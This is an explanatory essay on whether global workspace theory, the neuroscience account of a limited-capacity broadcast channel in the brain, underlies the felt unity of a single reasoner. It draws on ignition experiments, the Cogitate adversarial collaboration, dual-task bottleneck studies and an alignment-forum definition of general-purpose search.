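# Global workspace theory as a possible basis for felt cognitive unity

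## Felt unity, the global workspace and general search defined

Global workspace theory is an account of how a brain shares information among its parts. It proposes that a brain contains many specialised processes, which work in parallel and mostly unconsciously, and a narrow channel that makes one item at a time available to all of them. Psychologists and neuroscientists developed the theory to explain consciousness, but it also bears on people's impression that a single reasoner does their thinking.

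A woman walking to work is planning a weekend trip. She thinks about trains, then about money, then about whether her sister will be at home. These questions have little in common, yet it seems to her that the same thinker takes up each one and could equally drop the trip and turn to a crossword clue. Meanwhile she stays upright on an uneven pavement, reads shop signs without trying to and recognises a neighbour's face. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain-based version of the theory, point out that postural control, word reading and face processing all require complex computations but can run without attention. They add that subtracting 8 from 21 is computationally trivial but takes conscious effort. Much of the hard computing in the woman's head therefore happens outside the thinker she is aware of.

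Felt cognitive unity is the impression that a single reasoner, able to turn to any problem, does all of one's thinking. This impression might reflect a real feature of how the mind is built, and the global workspace is a candidate. If the workspace is that feature, it may itself be a general search process, one that can pursue any goal, or it may only coordinate specialist processes.

The feeling alone settles neither point, though people have relied heavily on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) recounts that Descartes could find no parts in himself as a thinking thing, judged himself "clearly one and entire", and concluded that the mind cannot be material, since everything material has parts. He inferred how the mind is made from how it appears to itself. If global workspace theory is correct, a mind with very many parts can appear to itself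 as one thing.

### Three kinds of unity

Philosophers use "unity of consciousness" to mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten and adds that the list is incomplete. Two of them are easy to confuse with felt cognitive unity.

Two experiences are phenomenally unified when having them together feels a certain way. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, give the example of someone who looks at a book while in pain. Seeing the book feels a certain way, and so does the pain. Having both at once also feels a certain way, and this joint experience includes the other two. The fact that someone is in both states does not logically imply that being in both feels a certain way. The philosopher Susan Hurley took seriously the possibility of partial unity, in which two experiences are each unified with a third but not with each other. Bayne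 and Chalmers suspect that this is impossible, but grant that they have no proof.

Access unity concerns what a person can do with the contents of her experiences. Suppose one mental state carries the information P and another carries the information Q. On Bayne and Chalmers's definition, the two states have access unity if the conjunction, P and Q, is available for verbal report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. The person only has to be able to use P and Q together, whether or not she does.

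Access unity can fail in healthy people, and Bayne and Chalmers illustrate this with an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds. After the letters vanished, a tone indicated which row to report. People got an average of 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row it was. Since they did not know which row the tone would pick, about ten of the twelve letters must have been available just after the display went off. Yet when Sperling asked for the whole display, people managed only 4.5 letters. They could access any one row, but not all three together. Bayne and Chalmers attribute this to an access bottleneck, a pathway that can carry only so much at a time. They concede that people may instead have access to the whole display for a moment and lose it in the act of reporting. On either reading, they see no reason to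 think that phenomenal unity broke down, because there was something it was like to see all the letters at once, whether they looked sharp or hazy.

Global workspace theory includes a bottleneck, and a narrow channel tends to make access unity fail as Bayne and Chalmers define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a weaker definition, on which contents have access unity when the same consuming systems can access them. A narrow channel fits this definition well, because successive contents reach the same systems. So the workspace may make all contents available to the same systems without making many available at once.

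Felt cognitive unity differs from the kinds of unity in the encyclopedia's list. The closest is the unity of self-consciousness, which is consciousness of oneself as the single subject of many conscious states. But a subject might only receive experiences, whereas the woman on her walk has the impression of somebody who works things out and could work out something else instead. Someone dozing in a warm bath with music on may have full phenomenal unity but hardly any sense of a reasoner at work. The woman may feel very much like one reasoner even during the seconds when she cannot hold the train times and the fares in mind together.

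Philosophers have raised three doubts about introspection as evidence of unity, which the encyclopedia reports in connection with phenomenal unity. Introspection may have a bottleneck of its own. It may be insensitive to disunity, so that a divided mind would still seem unified. Or it may itself unify what was separate before. According to the encyclopedia, how much force these doubts have is not straightforward. They also apply to felt cognitive unity, where the possible bottleneck in introspection could be the same channel that is proposed as the cause of the feeling.

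### From the blackboard to the workspace

The idea of a workspace came from computer science. In the 1970s a group at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program that recognised connected speech in a vocabulary of 1,000 words and interpreted 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes its design in detail. Speech is ambiguous at every level. If one stretch of sound may be "till" or "tell" and a later one "rings" or "brings", there are already four candidate phrases. Resolving such ambiguities takes several different kinds of knowledge, so the group wrote independent programs called knowledge sources. Some classified sounds, while others recognised words or parsed phrases. Each had a condition, which specified when it could contribute, and an action, which made the contribution.

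These programs communicated through a shared record, the blackboard. Any program could post a hypothesis there or modify another program's, and the change might then trigger a third program by satisfying its condition. A separate control mechanism directed processing time to the most promising next steps. Other groups applied the structure to image understanding and protein crystallography. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces how working systems of this kind shaped a general model.

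The psychologist Bernard Baars adopted the design as a model of the nervous system in his 1988 book. The University at Buffalo course page *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009) reproduces the central passages. Baars describes the global workspace as an information exchange and compares it to a classroom blackboard and a television station. Unconscious specialists compete or cooperate for access to it, and those that gain access can broadcast to every other specialist able to understand the message. There is no central executive to assign problems, and different processors may act as the executive for different jobs.

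The blackboard in Hearsay-II, an engineering system, held many rival hypotheses at once, at several levels from syllables to phrases, but the workspace in Baars's psychological theory is small. Stanislas Dehaene's current lectures at the Collège de France (Dehaene, in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*) describe it as a system of limited capacity to which only one coalition of processors sends its outputs at a time. A large shared database could also connect specialist processors, but it would not be serial, so it would be a poor candidate for the basis of the sense of thinking one thing at a time.

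Baars and Franklin (2003) reduce the theory to a few minimal assumptions: the brain is a collection of specialised networks, a fleeting memory distributes its focal contents widely among them, and the same memory serves to integrate input from many competing and cooperating networks. The traffic therefore runs both ways, and a diagram of it would be a loop:

> many specialists at work in parallel → competition for entry → workspace holding one content → broadcast → the same specialists, which respond and compete again

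Suppose a church clock strikes nine as the woman walks. Her auditory specialists register the strokes while others process her footing, the shop signs and the remembered price of a ticket. All of these compete to enter the workspace. The strokes get in, and because capacity is limited, they keep the others out for the moment. The content "it is nine" then reaches specialists that have no direct connection to hearing. Memory supplies the fact that the ticket office opens at nine, motor systems can quicken her pace, and language systems can put the time into words. Any of these responses may enter the workspace next.

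Baars located the workspace in a diffuse activating system that involves the reticular formation and the thalamus, structures deep in the brain. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, object that this does not distinguish how conscious a person is (awake, drowsy, comatose) from what the person is conscious of. Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a more specific account, the global neuronal workspace, in 1998, and Dehaene and Naccache developed it further. It identifies the workspace with neurons whose long axons link distant regions of cortex in both directions. A content enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity among these neurons. The neurons are denser in prefrontal and parietal cortex, but no single area is the workspace, and its extent changes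 as circuits join and leave. Mashour and colleagues liken it to a distributed "router".

Dehaene and Naccache name five kinds of system that the workspace must connect: perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. They write that this interconnection can explain the "subjective unitary nature of consciousness" and the feeling that people can manipulate conscious information more or less as they please. That comes close to felt cognitive unity. In their account, activity arises spontaneously in the workspace neurons, and the current context, goals and rewards select among the resulting patterns, with no inner homunculus deciding what enters. If they are right on both counts, the woman's impression is correct that contents pass one at a time but mistaken that someone inside is handling them.

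Dehaene now distinguishes the global availability of information from self-monitoring, in which a system represents itself, including what it knows and when it has made an error. The word "consciousness" is often used for both. The workspace accounts for availability, but an impression *of a reasoner* looks like self-representation, so it may need self-monitoring as well.

### General-purpose search

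The woman seems to find in herself a single reasoner that can take on anything. The nearest technical notion comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that it will serve a different goal when only the goal specification changes.

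Route-finding is the standard illustration. The algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") takes a map, a start and a destination and returns a route. The same code can plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle or, if only the destination is changed, a shorter one to Sacramento. Retargetability is useful even within a single search, because a route to Seattle may pass through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is a smaller problem of the same form. A* extends partial routes, using a rule of thumb such as straight-line distance to the destination to choose which to extend first, rather than generating complete routes and discarding the bad ones.

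A* can be retargeted only to different destinations, while humans can pursue a much wider range of goals. The essay's example is a man named Benito, whose jobs over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, moderating online debates and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. According to johnswentworth, people manage this mostly by reasoning about constraints. Someone with a crowded calendar who needs groceries first finds a free slot and then picks a shop, because time is scarce and shops are plentiful. The woman planning her trip may well choose the weekend before she looks at trains, for the same reason.

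General-purpose search, as defined here, covers only the planning part of problem solving; gathering information, building models of the world and carrying out the plan are separate abilities. It also doesn't have to solve every problem, which would take an unworkable amount of computation. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the essay, thought the definition was too broad. He pointed out that inverting a matrix to fit a line to data takes in a problem and returns the best answer without weighing alternatives, and he preferred to keep the word "search" for processes that evaluate proposals. He allowed that the phrase "fairly broad range" might exclude the case. Competition in the workspace differs from this kind of evaluation, because a candidate can win entry without being judged a good plan for a goal, as the clock strokes did.

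### What would make the workspace a correlate of the feeling

An architectural correlate of felt cognitive unity is a real feature of how the mind is built that the feeling reflects and varies with. The workspace has to meet three conditions to count as such a correlate.

The theory requires a global workspace, a channel of limited capacity whose content reaches many specialists. Plenty of connections between brain regions are not enough. Dehaene cites a review of tracer studies in macaques that found a core of frontal, parietal and superior temporal areas in which 92 per cent of the possible connections are present. Such dense wiring makes a broadcast possible, but it does not show that the broadcast happens or that it carries one content at a time.

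The feeling also has to vary with the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache observe that planning and controlling a novel strategy comes with a feeling of mental effort, which can disappear from tasks such as driving with practice. If felt cognitive unity follows the workspace, it should show a similar pattern, being strong while the woman weighs fares against her sister's plans and weaker for any part of the planning that has become routine. Comparing waking people with anaesthetised ones would be a poor test, because anaesthesia removes nearly everything at once. A more serious problem is that people report their feelings through the workspace itself, so their reports could vary with workspace activity even if the feeling did not.

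Finally, global workspace theory has to explain why the feeling arises. Showing that the feeling varies with workspace activity would not be enough, because a third factor, such as alertness, could drive both. An explanation would have to show why a system with this organisation comes to represent itself as one reasoner, rather than as a committee or not at all.

Even if the workspace met all three conditions, whether it searches would still be an open question. The television station in Baars's analogy can broadcast a route to every household in the country without being able to work one out. Hearsay-II, a system that engineers built, also separated transmitting results from working them out. The system as a whole did search, though always for one kind of goal, the highest-scoring interpretation of an utterance. Its knowledge sources generated and evaluated the hypotheses, and the blackboard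 recorded the results and passed them on.

The fact that people are retargetable doesn't show that the workspace does the searching. Benito is retargetable as a whole person. He could have a workspace, and feel like a single reasoner because of it, while specialists did the planning and the workspace only connected them. Ruling that out would require listing the components a search process needs and checking which of them the workspace itself supplies.

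## How one content wins the workspace and is broadcast

Felt cognitive unity can reflect a global workspace only if human brains have one. Much of the evidence that they do comes from experiments with stimuli so weak that people notice them only some of the time. Since the stimulus is the same every time, it can't explain any difference in brain activity between noticing it and missing it.

### From a flash to a report

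In *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience*, Dehaene (2026) describes an experiment with flashed digits that he published with Del Cul and Baillet in 2007. Each digit appeared for 16 milliseconds. A mask, a cluster of letters that interferes with seeing the digit, followed after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. People saw only the letters at the shortest delays and saw the digit at the longest. At about 50 milliseconds, they sometimes saw the digit and sometimes didn't.

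Suppose the digit is a 7 and the delay is 50 milliseconds. For the first 100 milliseconds, activity travels forward from the eye through the visual areas, where specialised processors analyse different aspects of the image in parallel. Over the next 100 milliseconds, neighbouring areas exchange signals in local loops. Up to this point, the response grows steadily with the strength of the stimulus, whether or not the person later sees the digit. Between about 200 and 300 milliseconds, higher areas send signals back to the areas that activated them and strengthen the activity there. If this feedback is strong enough, the activity ignites and lasts for a few hundred milliseconds, during which the person can name the 7, remember it or add 2 to it. Otherwise the activity fades, and the person reports only letters.

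Some rival theories place conscious perception earlier, in the local loops. Felt cognitive unity depends more on the later stage, because loops within vision would not make the 7 available for arithmetic. Dehaene also cites causal evidence that feedback matters. In a 2015 experiment, researchers disrupted signals from a motor area of the mouse brain back to the touch area, and the mice stopped using touch to guide their behaviour.

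The brain still does a good deal of processing on an unseen stimulus. In a 2016 experiment by King, Pescetelli and Dehaene, people who reported seeing nothing of a flashed grid still judged its orientation correctly 58 per cent of the time, better than chance. Magnetic recordings of brain activity showed that an unseen grid could pass through nearly all the same stages as a seen one, but with weaker and briefer activity. Dehaene concludes that an all-or-none separation "is true only in first approximation", and he now describes ignition as a fast divergence between two courses of activity.

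### Why only one rival wins

Feedback can make activity rise suddenly, and inhibition between rival contents limits this rise to one of them. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the two work together.

In the earlier example, the strokes of a church clock and the remembered price of a train ticket competed to enter the walking woman's workspace. Let A be the activity of the neurons that represent the strokes and B the activity of those that represent the price, each on a scale from 0 to 10. At every step each group doubles its own activity (self-excitation), loses an amount equal to its rival's activity (mutual inhibition) and loses a further 2 through decay:

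> new A = 2A − B − 2, and new B = 2B − A − 2

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 10 count as 10. If the strokes start at 5 and the price at 4, the competition runs as follows.

| Step | A (clock strokes) | B (ticket price) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

The lead has grown from one point to ten. The same rule produces a threshold when there is no rival. A content that starts at 3 climbs to 4, 6 and then 10, while one that starts at 1.5 falls to 1 and then 0. The threshold is 2, where doubling and decay cancel out.

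The rule also makes it hard to interrupt a winner. If the ticket price arrives with a strength of 6 when the strokes are at 10, its strength drops to 0 in a single step, even though it would have won alone. Two contents that both start at 5 drive each other to 0, so the rule allows at most one winner and sometimes produces none.

In this calculation the winner would stay at 10 forever, so a real brain needs some way to end an ignition. In a more realistic simulation that Dehaene and his colleagues published in 2003, neurons fire more slowly the longer they have been active. In this simulation too, a second stimulus could fail to ignite if it arrived while the first was still active. People show the same effect, known as the attentional blink.

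We should not read much into how easy such models are to build. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, notes that a handful of interacting neurons can implement the mechanisms that most neuroscientific theories propose. The calculation shows that self-excitation and mutual inhibition are enough to produce a single winner, but it does not show whether brains work this way.

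The rule does not factor in how useful a content is. *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access* (2026) treats the workspace as a single broadcast slot and points out that an emotionally salient content may win the slot over one that is more valuable for the task, because the salient one is easier to amplify. For example, a worry about her sister could push the fares out of the woman's mind just when she needs them.

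Real brains are noisy, so a stimulus near the threshold ignites only some of the time. *The Ignition Index* (2026), a study of language models, writes the theory's prediction as a curve:

> P(ignition) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s − s₀)))

Here s is the strength of the stimulus, s₀ is the threshold and β sets how steep the curve is. With a threshold of 0.5 and a β of 20, raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the chance of ignition from 12 to 88 per cent. With a β of 2, the same change raises it only from 45 to 55 per cent.

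### Evidence for a threshold

A steep curve in the average response could come from two distinct states or from a graded response. If the average response to a threshold stimulus is 5, every presentation may have produced about 5, or half may have produced 0 and half 10. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these possibilities by measuring how much the response varies between presentations. If there are two states, the variation should peak at the threshold, where some presentations produce one state and some the other, whereas a graded response should show no such peak, even if its curve is steep.

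The experiment used sounds because nearly all the earlier evidence came from vision. Twenty people listened to 200-millisecond vowels in continuous noise, at five levels of loudness, while 64 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). There were 160 presentations at each level and 160 of noise alone. After each one, the listeners identified the vowel and rated how audible it had been.

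Near the threshold, the ratings had two peaks, one at zero and one above the middle of the scale, and each of the twenty listeners' ratings varied most there. A graded model fitted the brain responses best for about the first 250 milliseconds. After that, a two-state model fitted best, with a probability above 95 per cent for most of the period up to 700 milliseconds. The team could then predict from brain activity alone whether a listener would report hearing the vowel. The prediction would rank a heard presentation above an unheard one more than three times in four.

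A report is either yes or no, so the two states might have come from deciding what to report. To check, Sergent and colleagues played the same sounds to the same people during unrelated tasks and occasionally asked what was on their minds. The two-state pattern was still there. Activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after a sound also predicted, better than chance, whether people would say the sound was on their minds. They said so 19 per cent of the times they were asked.

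However, one proposed sign of ignition, the P300, vanished when people had no task to do on the sounds. The P300 is a large positive wave in the EEG, and supporters of the theory had proposed it, especially its later part, the P3b, as a signature of conscious access. Sergent and colleagues attribute it to decision-making. They suggest that merely noticing something involves a smaller "global playground", in which brain areas share a content without any particular purpose, and that a task turns this into a workspace. Dehaene accepts in another lecture, *La "distillation" des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (2026), that the P3b is not always a reliable marker of conscious access.

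Researchers have also not settled whether activity lasts as long when people don't have to report. Cohen (2024) found a wave at about 250 to 300 milliseconds that tracked awareness of masked faces with or without a report, but the sustained pattern appeared only when people reported. Dehaene maintains that a sustained pattern can be found without a report in other data, citing a 2026 reanalysis he co-authored.

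The disappearance of the P3b may also matter for competition. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* mentions an interpretation that the P3b reflects broad inhibition of neurons irrelevant to the current content. If so, a content that people merely notice may suppress competing contents less than one they are working on.

Electrodes inside the brain can locate activity better than EEG. Dehaene describes a 2018 experiment in which monkeys looked towards a faint spot if they saw it and towards another point if they did not. At intermediate and high contrast, the responses of two visual areas, V1 and V4, reached the same level whether the monkey saw the spot or missed it. The difference was in prefrontal cortex, which ignited when the monkey reported seeing a spot, even if there had been none.

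Other monkey experiments bear directly on competition. When each eye receives a different image, monkeys, like people, see one and then the other. In 2022 Kapoor and colleagues showed monkeys upward motion in one eye and downward motion in the other. They inferred what the monkeys saw from their eye movements, so the animals did not have to report anything. Prefrontal neurons that code for each direction switched on and off as the perceived direction changed. One image therefore won even without a task, but the two images were competing for the same place in vision rather than across different kinds of content, as fares and clock strokes do.

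Evidence of broadcast has to show that the content itself reaches many parts of the brain. A 2021 brain-scanning study by Levinson and colleagues used images that each participant recognised about half the time. When participants recognised an image, researchers could decode its category (animal, face, house or object) from all the cortical regions involved, but not from subcortical structures. Subcortical structures may still help start an ignition. In recordings that Fang and colleagues made in human patients in 2025, synchrony began in the thalamus at around 200 milliseconds and then extended to prefrontal cortex.

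### The Cogitate test

In most of these experiments, researchers were testing their own theory. The Cogitate Consortium instead brought together supporters of the global neuronal workspace, supporters of integrated information theory, and neutral researchers. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, which its supporters locate mainly towards the back of the cortex. The two camps agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

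*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Researchers tracked blood flow in the brain with fMRI in 120 of them and measured the brain's magnetic fields with MEG in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All participants watched for particular targets among clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, half of the images belonged to categories irrelevant to the task.

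Supporters of global workspace theory predicted that prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw, including its category and orientation, whether or not it mattered for the task. They also predicted a brief ignition there 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appeared, a second ignition after it disappeared, and a short burst of synchrony between prefrontal cortex and the areas specialised for faces or objects.

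The prediction about disappearance failed most clearly. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one to the image's appearance and one to its disappearance. The method was probably sensitive enough to detect this pair, because the same analysis found it at 10 electrodes in visual cortex. A looser, exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both moments, but earlier than predicted.

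Using the prefrontal electrodes, the researchers could tell faces from objects about 70 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 50, and this worked for task-irrelevant images too. They could not tell which face or object a person was looking at, or which way a face was turned, although electrodes at the back of the brain revealed orientation about 95 per cent of the time. Only MEG gave any sign of orientation in prefrontal cortex, with 35 per cent accuracy against a chance level of 33, and that signal may have leaked from elsewhere.

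The agreed measure of synchrony supported neither theory. An exploratory measure found brief links between prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas at about the time global workspace theory predicted. Integrated information theory failed its most direct test, because the sustained synchrony it predicted at the back of the cortex did not appear.

Dehaene, who helped frame the predictions, replies that ignition at disappearance was never central to the theory. He points out that the protocol included the proviso "if this offset is consciously detected", and suggests that participants glanced at each image and then thought about something else. The experiment did not check whether people noticed each disappearance, so its data cannot confirm that the proviso applies. The consortium holds that a change from a face to a blank screen is a clear change in experience, which the workspace should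 have registered somehow.

Dehaene has stronger evidence on the missing contents. He argues that the recordings were too coarse to pick up fine detail in prefrontal cortex. Researchers recording from groups of prefrontal neurons in monkeys have decoded which of 10 to 15 pictures an animal was seeing, even when a new picture appeared every 100 milliseconds and the animal didn't have to report anything. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they had no single-neuron recordings.

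Dehaene also counts the brief prefrontal response to task-irrelevant images as a success for the theory. But he objects that every image was visible, so the experiment could not separate conscious from unconscious activity. The consortium answers that it wanted to test whether the proposed mechanisms are necessary for consciousness, and that a missing response is harder to explain away when the stimulus is clearly visible.

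Some evidence from 2026 favours his explanation of the missing offset response. In *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, the appearance of an image slowed people's responses to a sound, even when the image was irrelevant, while its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect. We would expect this if the images entered the workspace only briefly. But the inference assumes that whatever becomes conscious also delays a second task, which someone who doubts the workspace theory need not accept. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's current impasse to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. That assumption also makes the missing response look so damaging.

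The Cogitate Consortium ran a second experiment, in which a demanding video game made people miss some of the images. Dehaene has shown early results in which the P3b appeared only after participants received a signal to report. As of September 2026, the consortium's *Publications* page listed no results paper for the experiment. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in mice and non-human primates.

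### What felt unity needs from the architecture

To explain felt cognitive unity, the workspace needs both selection and wide availability. A large shared database would lack selection. If contents did not reach the same specialists, there would be no reason for it to seem that a single thinker takes up each of the woman's questions in turn. Selection and wide availability can exist without each other. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical account of wide availability and lists competition, seriality and the suppression of rivals among the things it does not yet explain.

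Neither selection nor broadcast has to depend on prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues distinguish the computational core of each theory from its proposed location in the brain, and say that they tested the location. If prefrontal cortex is unnecessary, parietal and temporal areas might still select one content and share it widely, in which case the argument for unity would still hold. Defenders of the argument would have to say which areas do this and show that contents arrive there, because the theory could never be refuted if they moved the workspace after every failed prediction.

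A more modest possibility is that prefrontal cortex receives categories but not details. The workspace would then carry "a face", and only visual cortex would represent which way the head is turned. That would be awkward for an account of phenomenal unity, because people see which way the head is turned. It could be less awkward for an account of felt cognitive unity, because the contents the woman uses to plan her trip, such as "the ticket office opens at nine", are already abstract.

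The argument would fail without broadcast. Sergent and colleagues concede that the late activity in their passive listeners may have stayed within the temporal lobes, and that the apparent frontal activity may have been an artefact of EEG. If so, people could notice a sound without its content being broadcast, and the workspace could explain unity only for contents that people use.

Evidence for a threshold also gives less support than it might seem to for the claim that the workspace selects one content at a time. An experiment with one faint vowel can show that the vowel either ignites or fails to, but not that a second, unrelated content would have had to wait. To test that, researchers have to give people two tasks at once.

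## Why central decisions wait in line

When two tasks come in quick succession, people respond to the second one late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It occurs even when one task uses the ears and voice and the other uses the eyes and hands, so competition for the same senses or muscles can't explain it. A workspace that carries one piece of content at a time would produce such a delay. Several other arrangements would too, including one with no central channel.

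### The three-stage model

The usual explanation divides each task into three stages. In perception (A), the brain identifies the stimulus; in the central decision (B), it selects a response; and in the response stage (C), it carries out that response. The perception and response stages of one task can overlap with any stage of the other task, but only one central decision can run at a time, which makes that stage a bottleneck.

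Researchers call the gap between the two stimuli the stimulus-onset asynchrony, or SOA. Timed from the first stimulus, the first decision ends at A1 + B1, and the brain finishes perceiving the second stimulus at SOA + A2. The second decision starts at whichever of these times is later. Adding the second decision and response, and subtracting the gap so that timing starts from the second stimulus, gives the second response time:

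> RT2 = max(A1 + B1, SOA + A2) + B2 + C2 − SOA

Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds, the decision 250 and the response 100, so either task alone takes 450 milliseconds. If the second stimulus appears 50 milliseconds after the first, it is ready for a decision at 150 milliseconds, but the first decision runs until 350. The second task waits 200 milliseconds, and its response time rises to 650. If the gap is 300 milliseconds, the second stimulus is ready at 400, after the first decision has ended, and the response time is 450 again. The wait disappears once the gap reaches 250 milliseconds. Below that, each millisecond taken off the gap adds a millisecond to the second response time.

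A delay alone would be weak evidence for this model, since any distraction could slow people down. The model's predictions about lengthening a single stage are more distinctive. The table shows the second response time, in milliseconds, when one stage lasts 50 milliseconds longer than in the example.

| Stage made 50 ms longer | RT2 at a gap of 50 ms | RT2 at a gap of 300 ms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | 450 |
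| Perception, second task | 650 | 500 |
| Decision or response, second task | 700 | 500 |
| Perception or decision, first task | 700 | 450 |
| Response, first task | 650 | 450 |

When the gap between the two stimuli is short, slower perception of the second stimulus does not delay the second response, because the second task would have been waiting during that time anyway. Lengthening the decision in the first task delays the second response, but lengthening the movement does not.

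### Testing the stages

In *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, Sigman and Dehaene (2005) tested these predictions by having people decide whether a number was larger or smaller than 45 and whether a tone was high or low. One group always did the number task first and another the tone task, with gaps of up to about a second. The researchers made the number task harder in three ways. They spelled the number out as a word, which should slow perception, chose numbers close to 45, which should slow the decision, or asked for two taps on the key instead of one, which should slow the response.

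All three changes had the predicted effects. When the number task came second, spelling the number out slowed people by 68 milliseconds at long gaps but had no significant effect at short ones. Numbers close to 45 slowed them by about 90 milliseconds at either gap, and double tapping by more than 200. When the number task came first, spelling the number out also delayed the answer to the tone by 87 milliseconds, and numbers close to 45 delayed it by 100, but only at short gaps. Double tapping slowed the answer to the number by 175 milliseconds but did not delay the answer to the tone.

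Sigman and Dehaene modelled the central stage as a noisy accumulation of evidence that ends when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and evidence grows by an average of α per millisecond, the stage takes 1/α milliseconds on average, but the noise makes its duration vary widely. Only changes to the central stage should therefore make response times more variable. In a separate experiment with the number task alone, double tapping added 249 milliseconds to the average response time but almost nothing to the variability of response times. Closeness to 45 added only 41 milliseconds to the average but clearly increased the variability. They estimated that the central stage of the simplest number task lasts about 550 milliseconds, compared with 180 for perception and response together. A person could therefore make fewer than two such decisions a second.

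The simple queue model needed a correction because each task took longer when it came first than when it came second, even with a gap of a full second. People took 720 milliseconds to judge a tone that came first and 518 to judge one that came second. Sigman and Dehaene suggest that part of this time may go into preparing to do two tasks in a set order.

*Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2006) describes a second experiment in which the order of the stimuli was unpredictable and people could choose which to answer first. When both stimuli appeared together, the two responses came within 150 milliseconds of each other in only 0.8 per cent of trials. Which response came first depended partly on which stimulus people had finished perceiving first. People were equally likely to start with either task when the tone preceded the number by about 100 milliseconds, and the tone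 needed a longer head start over digits than over spelled-out numbers. The number's closeness to 45 did not affect the order, although it slowed the number task at least as much as spelling did. The stimuli therefore seem to queue in the order in which people finish perceiving them, without an inner manager choosing between them.

This rule has exceptions. People can follow instructions to answer in a particular order, and participants were biased towards the number task. When they answered the tone first, they took an average of 1,142 milliseconds if the number followed within 300 milliseconds, compared with 964 milliseconds at longer gaps. A purely passive queue would not slow the first task, so the researchers added active steps in which the brain sets up one task and then disengages from it.

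### Looking for the queue in the brain

Response times show only the end of the process, so researchers have to follow both tasks through the brain at once to see where the second one waits. Ordinary fMRI, which measures blood flow, is too slow for this. In *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, Yue, Newton and Marois (2025) used a scanner that took an image every 199 milliseconds. Their 26 participants learned to answer each of eight sounds with a particular eye movement and each of eight colours with a particular finger. Having so many alternatives slowed a single response to about a second, which made the decision stage long enough to observe. People took 1,607 milliseconds to answer the second stimulus when it came 300 milliseconds after the first, but 1,072 milliseconds when it came 1,500 milliseconds after.

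For each task, the team trained a classifier to recognise from brain activity which of the eight stimulus-response pairs a person was handling, so they could trace when information about each task appeared in each region. In the auditory cortex, information about a sound arrived on time even when the sound was the second stimulus. In the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active in many kinds of demanding task, information about the first task followed its normal course, but information about the second peaked about 700 milliseconds late. Second-task activity in this network also tended to start later in people whose second response was more delayed, although the timing of its peak did not show this pattern.

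These areas overlap with those that Dehaene and his colleagues assign to the workspace, and Yue and colleagues note a similarity between the two ideas. But Yue and colleagues place the bottleneck partly outside the network, because the motor area for the hand or the eyes helped select the response as well as execute it. The bottleneck may therefore be a temporary combination of the general network and whichever specialist area the task needs. They suggest that other specialist areas would replace the motor areas in tasks that require no movement.

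Recordings with finer timing show a less orderly queue. In *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference*, Marti, King and Dehaene (2015) used recordings of the brain's magnetic fields to track how people processed two tasks. The brain processed both tasks in parallel for several hundred milliseconds. Beyond about 500 milliseconds, the two chains of processing began to "repel each other", with first-task processes becoming shorter and second-task processes becoming longer or starting later. The later start is consistent with a queue, but the shortening is not, because in the three-stage model the first task runs exactly as it would alone.

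Competition between contents would explain the shortening better than a line in which the second task waits passively. In the calculation where clock strokes competed with a ticket price, even the winner lost some activity to its rival. That calculation can't reproduce the shortening, but it suggests why a waiting task might affect the one ahead of it. Yue and colleagues found no such shortening in the multiple-demand network, but blood flow tracks timing only coarsely, so they could have missed a small one.

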